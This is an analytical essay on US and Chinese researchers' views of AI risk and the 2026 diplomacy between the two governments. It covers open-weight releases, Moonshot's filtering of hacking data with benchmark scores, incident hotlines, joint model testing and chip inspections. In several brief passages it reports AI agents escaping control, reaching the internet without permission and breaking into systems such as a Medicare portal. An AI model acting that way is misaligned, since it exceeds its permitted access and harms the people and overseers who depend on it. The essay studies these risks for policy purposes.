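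More bluntly, Yann LeCun of New York University told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", largely because language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan well. Zeng Yi also thinks current AI doesn't really understand anything, but he sees this as a danger because people will trust it too much.

Worry about catastrophe isn't the consensus among American researchers either. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of US-based AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Those experts may still fear a small chance of disaster, and Pew surveyed them before the accidents of 2026.

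### Point by point

Researchers seem to disagree more within each country than between the two about what might go wrong. Zeng's view, for example, is closer to Lifland's than Lifland's is to LeCun's. But Chinese and US researchers differ much more clearly on who is responsible and whose government to fear.

| Subject | In China | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin warn of hacking first and biological attacks later | Russell signed the same warning; Amodei is more afraid of misuse by the Chinese state |
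| Loss of control | Xue's most concerning risk, but a "medium-low" priority for CAICT | A main reason to slow down for Amodei; speculative for Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Recursive self-improvement | Xue would avoid it without human engineers; BAAI's panel hoped it would speed progress | The main worry of the employees' letter; Amodei wants a legal speed limit |
| Expected timing | In 2024 Huang Tiejun expected AI to match people in everything within about 20 years | Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm in 6 to 12 months; Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades |
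| Reliability of agents | Zhang Ya-Qin wants a responsible person or organisation behind every agent | Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company |
| Social stability | The top concern of Chen Yixin, the security minister | Mostly a matter of jobs and economic disruption |
| Slowing down | Zeng would stop short of superintelligence; Eric Xu of Huawei would speed up | Amodei would slow down, Lifland would pause, and many companies oppose new limits |
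| Blame for the race | American chip controls and rivalry | Commercial pressure and authoritarian competitors |

The two countries agree most about agents. The accidents of 2026 showed that agents sometimes ignore their limits, and unreliable agents are bad for business in both countries. The Singapore Consensus sets out ten principles for managing agents, drawing on guidance from the US, China, Singapore and the EU. One is to give an agent only the access its task requires, and another is to make sure people can interrupt it.

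Chinese and US researchers differ mainly on how soon loss of control might happen. On cyberattacks, scientists from both sides signed the same one-year forecast. Xu suggested that Americans at the leading laboratories may expect trouble with control sooner because they work with more computing power and see models before release. Another possible reason is that they talk mostly to one another. Huang's 20-year estimate is old by the standards of the field, so the gap may have narrowed.

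People in both countries also complain that governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from the same month as the Wired article, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Xue makes the same complaint in the terms of public administration.

Chinese and US concerns conflict over social stability. Chen worries that deepfakes and foreign influence operations will weaken the state's hold on what people believe. In Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, Amodei says his primary concern is that authoritarian governments, above all China's, will build the most powerful AI and use it for permanent military superiority or incredibly deep repression. Misuse by others and AI systems with serious alignment problems come second. Chen therefore sees a stronger state as protection against AI, while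 Amodei sees it as the worst case, and no technical safety standard will settle that disagreement.

It also affects how each side hears the other's proposals. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This would reassure an American reader, but a Chinese reader could fairly take it as a proposal that China should agree to stay behind. That reading helps explain why Chinese officials rejected his September warning, and it is more likely because he wants to tighten chip controls while asking for cooperation.

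Some Chinese readers have noticed the more cooperative side of Anthropic's position. A commentary from Fudan University explains that Anthropic sees little use in pausing alone, and that its idea depends on laboratories in several countries stopping together under verification. That would require both the US and China to take part. The commentary is about how Anthropic has built a "narrative" around safety, so it is hardly an endorsement, but it describes the company's reasoning fairly.

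The common explanation for the race, commercial pressure, is more convincing than either country's complaint about the other. The American employees say they can't slow down alone because they face competition from other companies as well as other countries. Chinese developers also compete fiercely with one another. Each government has made the race worse, but companies in each country would race one another even if the other country did not exist.

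### Superintelligence or useful products?

The companies' own statements contradict the common claim that Americans are trying to build superintelligence while the Chinese are building useful products. Kyle Chan of Brookings makes a more careful version of the claim, about what China *mainly* wants.

DeepSeek describes its mission as unravelling the mystery of AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company put research into new kinds of model ahead of building applications because its goal was AGI. Z.ai says it is dedicated to AGI that benefits humanity. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, a much larger company with many other products, went further in September 2025, when he called AGI only a starting point and said the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass humans in every area.

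Chinese models have also begun to do some of the work that worries the American employees. Willison's examples of automated AI research include Anthropic producing 80 percent of its code with its own coding tool, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 designing a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. Designing a chip is only part of the cycle of self-improvement, but it suggests that Moonshot is interested in frontier AI.

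The American half of the claim is no better. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that hundreds of companies signed, says America will win by bringing AI into "factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms, and main street businesses". Chan describes China's plan in almost exactly the same way.

A company can say its mission is AGI without doing much to pursue it, and the term helps attract investors and talented researchers. Chan may still be right about the Chinese government and most of the country's AI firms. But the few companies near the frontier matter most for a comparison of catastrophic risk, and at least three of the Chinese ones say they want AGI or more. They do have much less computing power than their US counterparts. If that is the main difference, it could disappear as China makes more chips, whereas a lack of interest in AGI would be more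 likely to last.

The founders' views of the danger also resemble those of their American counterparts. Tang Jie of Z.ai was among the initial signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on limits that no AI may cross. The head of MIRI, one of the American organisations most pessimistic about AI, also signed it. Like Amodei, Tang warns about AI while racing to build it, and both men could say that someone less careful would otherwise build it first.

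### The dispute over open weights

The largest practical difference is that most leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, while the leading American laboratories avoid doing so with their best models. But opinions on the practice don't divide by country in the same way. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a declaration that open-weight releases are irreversible and that governments should delay the most dangerous ones by law, while much of the American industry defends open-weight release.

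The argument escalated in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft organised its letter in response. According to Willison, 235 companies signed it, including Nvidia and Amazon, and OpenAI joined later. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang used his first post on X to promote it. Anthropic did not sign. It replied three days later that it had never advocated a ban, and that a ban would do nothing about bad actors because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

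The commercial argument for openness in Microsoft's letter is that open models are cheap, increase competition, and let customers adapt them without depending on one supplier. The safety argument is that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models to find and fix weaknesses. Outside researchers can also examine an open model, whereas a closed one may fail in ways they can't detect. The signatories admit that developers lose control of the weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

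Amodei accepts the commercial points but disputes the claim about defenders. He thinks open models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, and is most worried about biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. He would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and judge each one by its results.

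The balance between attack and defence probably depends on the field. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to millions of computers within days, so giving defenders good tools quickly helps a lot, although many hospitals and utilities are slow to install repairs. Nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly. The argument for open weights is therefore much stronger for hacking than for biology, and a developer could reasonably release a model that is good at hacking after removing its knowledge of dangerous pathogens.

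The London signatories would instead give defenders early access to closed models after verifying their identities. This would work well for a large American bank. It is less attractive to a hospital in Brazil or Beijing, because Washington cut off every foreign user of Anthropic's newest models in a single evening in June. As long as that can happen again, foreign defenders have a good reason to want the models' weights on their own computers, even if open release is riskier for the world as a whole.

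Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. Nvidia and Microsoft earn more when people run any model. Open weights have won Chinese developers customers they might not have won otherwise.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried a compromise. It trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, and removed material about cyberattacks so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. The company promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

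Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage of training by trial and reward. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

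To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Each model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the target run code the model had chosen. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the other models' scores.

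| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent. But further training had raised the score by 57 points since K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain, so the model Moonshot released is still far more dangerous than K3 if hackers use it.

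This result is disappointing because filtering training data is a promising method. The London signatories recommended it as one of the few possible safeguards for open models, although they meant for biology, and the Singapore Consensus describes it as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Filtering may work better for biology than for hacking, because breaking software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of programming agents. Knowledge of dangerous viruses is narrower, and most customers never need it.

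Anyone who finds K3.1 Pro too weak can download DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also open and scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Moonshot made its product less useful but the world only slightly safer. Its position resembles that of the careful team in the 2013 race model, which usually loses to a reckless rival.

Maier reports that Moonshot justifies releasing the weights on the grounds that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company also wants the ability to spread gradually so that defenders can benefit. This is a sensible way to avoid sudden shocks, but it sets no upper limit on what can be released, because whatever the closed laboratories sell today becomes acceptable to give away a few months later. At METR's rate of doubling, a model three months behind the frontier can handle tasks a little over half as long as the best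 model can.

Under this principle, Moonshot would also slow its open releases if American laboratories slowed down, even without a treaty. Otherwise, even a developer that follows the principle will end up publishing models that today's scientists would consider too dangerous to release.

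## What do the researchers want from the two governments, and what have they got?

Apart from the call to stop developing superintelligence, most of the researchers' proposals to Washington and Beijing are modest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and asks for work on narrow issues where the two countries clearly share a risk. Concordia AI's newsletter collected her list of proposals and several others in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. On the American side, Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, for the Carnegie Endowment, that a grand bargain is neither realistic nor desirable.

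### Warning each other about accidents

Xiao warns that a government could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. The proposed remedy is a direct channel between the two governments, so that if a company loses control of an agent, its government can warn the other in time to prevent retaliation. In a Cold War precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

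A useful warning would have to include details the other side could check, such as when the agent escaped, which servers it used and which accounts it took over. The sender could keep the model secret, but would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a product. If the receiver confirmed the intrusion, it would reveal which of its systems a foreign agent could enter, so it might prefer to say nothing if the agent had entered a military network.

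Washington also can't use the channel to warn Beijing about an accident until someone reports it to Washington, and that can be slow. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about its agent and the Medicare portal. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Since November 2025, China has required most network operators to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident within four hours. Neither California nor China designed these rules for warning a foreign country.

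Slow reporting matters more once a channel exists, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China suffers 100 intrusions from American servers, of which 30 are accidents and 70 are attacks by the US government. The US government warns China about 80 percent of the accidents, but it also passes off 20 percent of the attacks as accidents by sending false warnings.

| | Accidents | State attacks | Share that are accidents |
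|---|---|---|---|
| Washington sends a warning | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Washington says nothing | 6 | 56 | 10% |

Before the hotline existed, Beijing would have put the chance of an accident at 30 percent. A warning raises that estimate to 63 percent, which might be enough to delay retaliation. But if no warning comes, the estimate falls to 10 percent, because Beijing expects to be told about real accidents. A government that has a hotline but can't quickly learn about its own companies' accidents could therefore be worse off than one without a hotline.

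The two sides would also need to agree on what is serious enough to report. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites a British count of 306 incidents of AI escaping control in July. Reporting every such incident would mean about ten warnings a day, and officials would soon stop reading them.

One way to choose is to agree in advance on the signs that usually come before a crisis, which intelligence agencies call "indications and warning". *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how three American researchers presented a version for loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing in April. An agent reaching the internet without permission would be an obvious sign to include, since OpenAI's staff saw this happen weeks before the Hugging Face breach. But most such signs are not followed by a crisis, and each time a government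 reported one, it would reveal to its rival something about how its laboratories work.

### Testing models together

Singer thinks the two governments should start by discussing how to test models for extreme risks. They could compare methods, such as how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave. More ambitiously, each country could run the same tests on its own models and exchange the scores, or let the other side test its models directly.

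Comparing methods reveals the least information. Singer would still withhold the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data from a model, and specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. He thinks the US government should work closely with the leading developers to avoid leaking secrets by accident, while keeping their commercial interests in mind.

Exchanging scores is harder, because a government that learns how many defended networks a rival's model can break into learns how useful the model is as a weapon as well as how hazardous it is. Each side would have a reason to report low scores. The scores would also be hard to compare unless both sides used the same instructions, time limits and tools.

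Direct testing would require more of the Americans. Americans can already test open-weight Chinese models without permission, as the US government's testing centre did with DeepSeek's in 2025. American companies don't offer their best models in China, so Chinese testers would need special access. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Reciprocity in testing would mean giving Chinese testers access that Washington has been trying to restrict.

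Singer is optimistic because Shanghai AI Laboratory has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said the results resemble his company's. This is encouraging, because two groups can usefully compare tests only if both take the danger seriously. But Clark's is a single remark about one laboratory, and Chinese tests of loss of control have produced considerably different results.

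### Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". Both countries accepted a similar duty in 2004, when they voted for UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such actors.

Companies that sell access to AI models could check who their customers are and share details of the accounts they close for hacking, so that a criminal banned from Claude can't move to Qwen. Each country would have to reveal something about how it detects abuse, and probably the identities of some of its own users. The two governments could also exchange advice on protecting unreleased models from theft, though each has good reason to suspect that the other is the most likely to steal them.

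None of this affects models people have already downloaded. Delaying the release of the most dangerous open-weight models would do much more, but it would mainly burden Chinese developers. Cai accepts cyberattacks and AI-enabled fraud as subjects for cooperation, but warns against using security as an all-purpose excuse to restrict open-source models. So the goal Bessent emphasised in May depends heavily on a measure that Chinese negotiators are likely to resist.

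It is also hard to say who counts as "non-state". Files leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a private Chinese company, showed that it had hacked foreign targets for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate most of an espionage campaign. A deal limited to criminals and terrorists would not cover such groups, which would make it easier to sign but less useful to the companies they attack.

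### "Safe zones" and the obstacles to joint research

Xue Lan has suggested "safe zones", subjects on which the two countries could work together despite their rivalry. To work in practice, a zone would need a published list of subjects and a promise from both governments not to punish researchers for studying them. Participants would have to share their methods and results within the zone but could keep their models secret.

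It is hard to draw the boundary because much safety research also makes AI more capable. For instance, training models on people's ratings of their answers was partly meant to improve their behaviour, but it also turned awkward text generators into popular products. Methods for detecting whether a model recognises a test, or shared definitions of an AI accident, seem safer to share. Xiao's list includes joint exercises in which officials act out an AI crisis, which would require the two countries to share almost no technology.

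American law makes even modest joint work risky. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI, which hosted the Beijing conference, on its Entity List, so sending it controlled technology requires a licence. The department had added Z.ai that January. Showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. Published research is largely exempt, which helps explain why scientists from both countries can write a joint research agenda but would struggle to examine an unreleased model together.

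The main government agreement on scientific cooperation offers little help because, when the two countries renewed it for five years in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. After the May 2026 summit, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* gathered specialists' views on scientific ties under a heading that described progress as "uneven".

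From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It led to prosecutions of academics, and several of the cases collapsed. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, and 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

Chinese lawmakers widened the counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover any documents or data related to national security, without clearly defining which ones qualify. A Chinese engineer who describes a model's dangerous behaviour to an American colleague may have no way of knowing whether the information is a state secret. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

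### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Singer judges that the talks failed to make meaningful progress because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI's newsletter treats this as a result of the Geneva talks, which makes the talks look more successful than Singer allows. But the promise was easy to make, because the United States had already made it on its own in 2022 and neither country had shown any wish to let a computer start a nuclear war.

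Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, wants Britain, France and Russia to join it, and wants the US and China to work out detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on which uses are acceptable. An AI system that sorts satellite images does a very different job from one that recommends a launch, but a leader with ten minutes to decide may depend on both. Such detailed rules would require each military to describe part of its warning system to the other.

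The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the meeting's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the talks on 19 May but did not say what they would cover (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a wider agenda than Bessent's when he urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

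Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. In July, sources told Reuters that the governments were aiming for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In the meantime, Xi gave a speech in Shanghai on keeping AI under human control. The speech didn't commit China to anything with the United States, but it probably made it easier for Chinese officials to discuss loss of control with Americans, since they could now quote their leader.

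### The September summit

The first exchange took place at trade talks in New York around 20 September. China's Commerce Ministry counted it as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). A quarrel over tariffs could stop AI safety talks held by trade negotiators, but these officials were already meeting regularly.

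Since May, the subject had broadened, and OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their agents. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reports that Bessent now wanted an emergency line and a shared understanding of the main AI risks, including agents that escape control.

Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the summit's working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

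The two governments didn't settle on a name for the technology. The White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. The Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters because scientists already use "superintelligence" in a narrower sense, and some of them want to prohibit it. The two sides evidently need the discussion of terminology that Xiao suggested.

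CNN's report on the near-boarding of a Chinese ship may have added urgency to the New York talks, but it can't have been the origin of the idea. It appeared on 18 September, two days before the talks began. The governments had agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and Chinese experts had already proposed an incident channel by then. Wang Zhiyuan suggests that the report explains the agreement, but concedes that neither government has linked the two.

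### What followed in October and November

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published in October by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what the November round of talks might cover. The two sides would first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what should happen if a country failed to report one. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a say, and quoted a California state senator who thought his state could build trust with China while the federal government moved slowly.

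This list is more specific than anything the White House published, and it covers most of what the September announcement left open. Posts from an account like this aren't formal government statements, but the account is unlikely to have published an agenda the negotiators disliked. The point about consequences is the boldest, because neither country has accepted penalties for reporting an AI accident late, and it's difficult to see who would impose them.

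Bessent said in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is close to what Singer had asked for. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

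Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for the two countries to address AI security risks together, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump could still agree to a bilateral hotline, but his position suggests that this may be close to the limit of what he would accept. After the September summit, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

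The clearest result was a promise about weapons. Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. As worded, this goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024. But Bessent once described it as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only "major" operations. A drone that chooses its own target might break the first version of the promise without breaking the second.

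Human involvement can also be a weak safeguard. People were involved at every stage of the near-boarding of the Chinese ship, and most of them believed the report. In Wang's retelling of the CNN story, one senior analyst reread the report at the last moment and saw that it was wrong. If that analyst had been off duty, the operation could have gone ahead without breaking the promise.

No detailed outcome of a November round of the AI dialogue appears to have been published by early December. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin dated 24 November, proposes that later talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The researchers have got a dialogue and a hotline in principle, with testing on the agenda, but there is still no public sign that the hotline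 is ready to use.

### The case against talking to Beijing

The Washington Post's editorial page and Bessent were among those in Washington who objected to the Capitol Hill discussion with Zeng and Xue. About two weeks later, Bessent presented official AI talks as one of the summit's main achievements, so he presumably objected less to talking with China than to who was doing it and on what terms.

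Many critics fear that talks would weaken the controls on advanced chips. China did press for relief at the Geneva meeting, and a negotiator who badly wants a safety agreement may be tempted to loosen the controls to get one. Singer proposes refusing any exchange of "chips for safety" and keeping the agenda narrow. Washington seems to have done this so far. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls weren't on the agenda in September, according to Wang. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls further, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

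That answers the fear of a giveaway, but analysts expect the new restrictions to test the goodwill between the two countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) lists chips among the disputes the leaders left unresolved. China may eventually ask why it should discuss safety with a country that is trying to limit its computing power.

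Another objection is that American strength protects people better than promises do. Bessent says American laboratories need to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using. A lead helps defenders find flaws first, but it doesn't protect against an accident at an American company, and the most serious known escapes of 2026 came from American models. Cai adds that the harder each country seeks safety through superiority, the less safe both may become. Bessent also says that keeping humans in charge of major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". The same could be said of a hotline, since it needn't slow any laboratory down.

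Critics also worry that China would learn more from the talks than it gave away. But former US officials argued in July that the dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials would learn from the talks too, which is a good reason to limit what negotiators discuss, as Singer proposes, but a weak reason to stay away. Kelly and colleagues point out that China and others will write the rules whether or not Americans take part.

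A more practical doubt is that a hotline can fail in the crisis it was meant for if one side refuses to talk in order to show anger. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his counterpart, and China's defence ministry refused. Supporters can answer that an unanswered call does little harm, and that a line run by specialists for routine technical warnings may be more likely to stay in use than one to a minister's office.

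China has its own complaints about cooperation on American terms. Jiemian (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles when the United States and nine other countries signed an AI declaration in November. Cai wants developing countries included for the same reason. A wider forum would be fairer but a poor place to discuss how each country's best models break into networks.

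### Can anyone check the promises?

Verification is the most serious difficulty, because governments have signed arms control agreements and then ignored them. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspections, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

There is a strong argument for starting with the smaller proposals, because they require little trust between the two countries. A country that receives a warning about a rogue agent can check it against its own network logs, and one that learns of a better safety test can try it at home to see whether it works. The promise about military decisions is much harder to verify, because no outsider can tell from watching a missile whether a person approved the launch, and neither military is going to show the other its software.

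Limits on training powerful models fall in between, because training needs thousands of chips, which inspectors can count. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit set out how inspections might work. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, a short code from which nobody could reconstruct the model. The developer would keep a record of its training runs, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check that the fingerprints matched the record. The developer would have to reveal where its chips were and roughly what it had trained, but not the finished model.

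Random checks can detect a forbidden training run by examining relatively few chips. If 1 percent of a developer's chips took part in the run, inspectors who examined 300 of the developer's chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did (1 − 0.99^300), however many chips the developer owned. If 0.1 percent took part, the chance would fall to 26 percent, and inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips to reach 95 percent. Training a frontier model takes far more than 0.1 percent of a large company's chips, so the sampling is unlikely to be the weak point.

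The weak point is chips that inspectors don't know about. A government could hide a data centre, though a large one uses as much electricity as a city and is hard to conceal from satellites. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a given model needs, so any limit would gradually become ineffective unless the two countries kept lowering it. And inspections can't easily stop a laboratory from making an existing model more dangerous with a small amount of extra training.

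Shavit's scheme also depends on who makes the chips. As long as Chinese developers use American designs, the United States can influence what those chips record. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If they catch up, neither country will trust a chip that only the other understands, so inspectors will need a recording system that both have helped to design.
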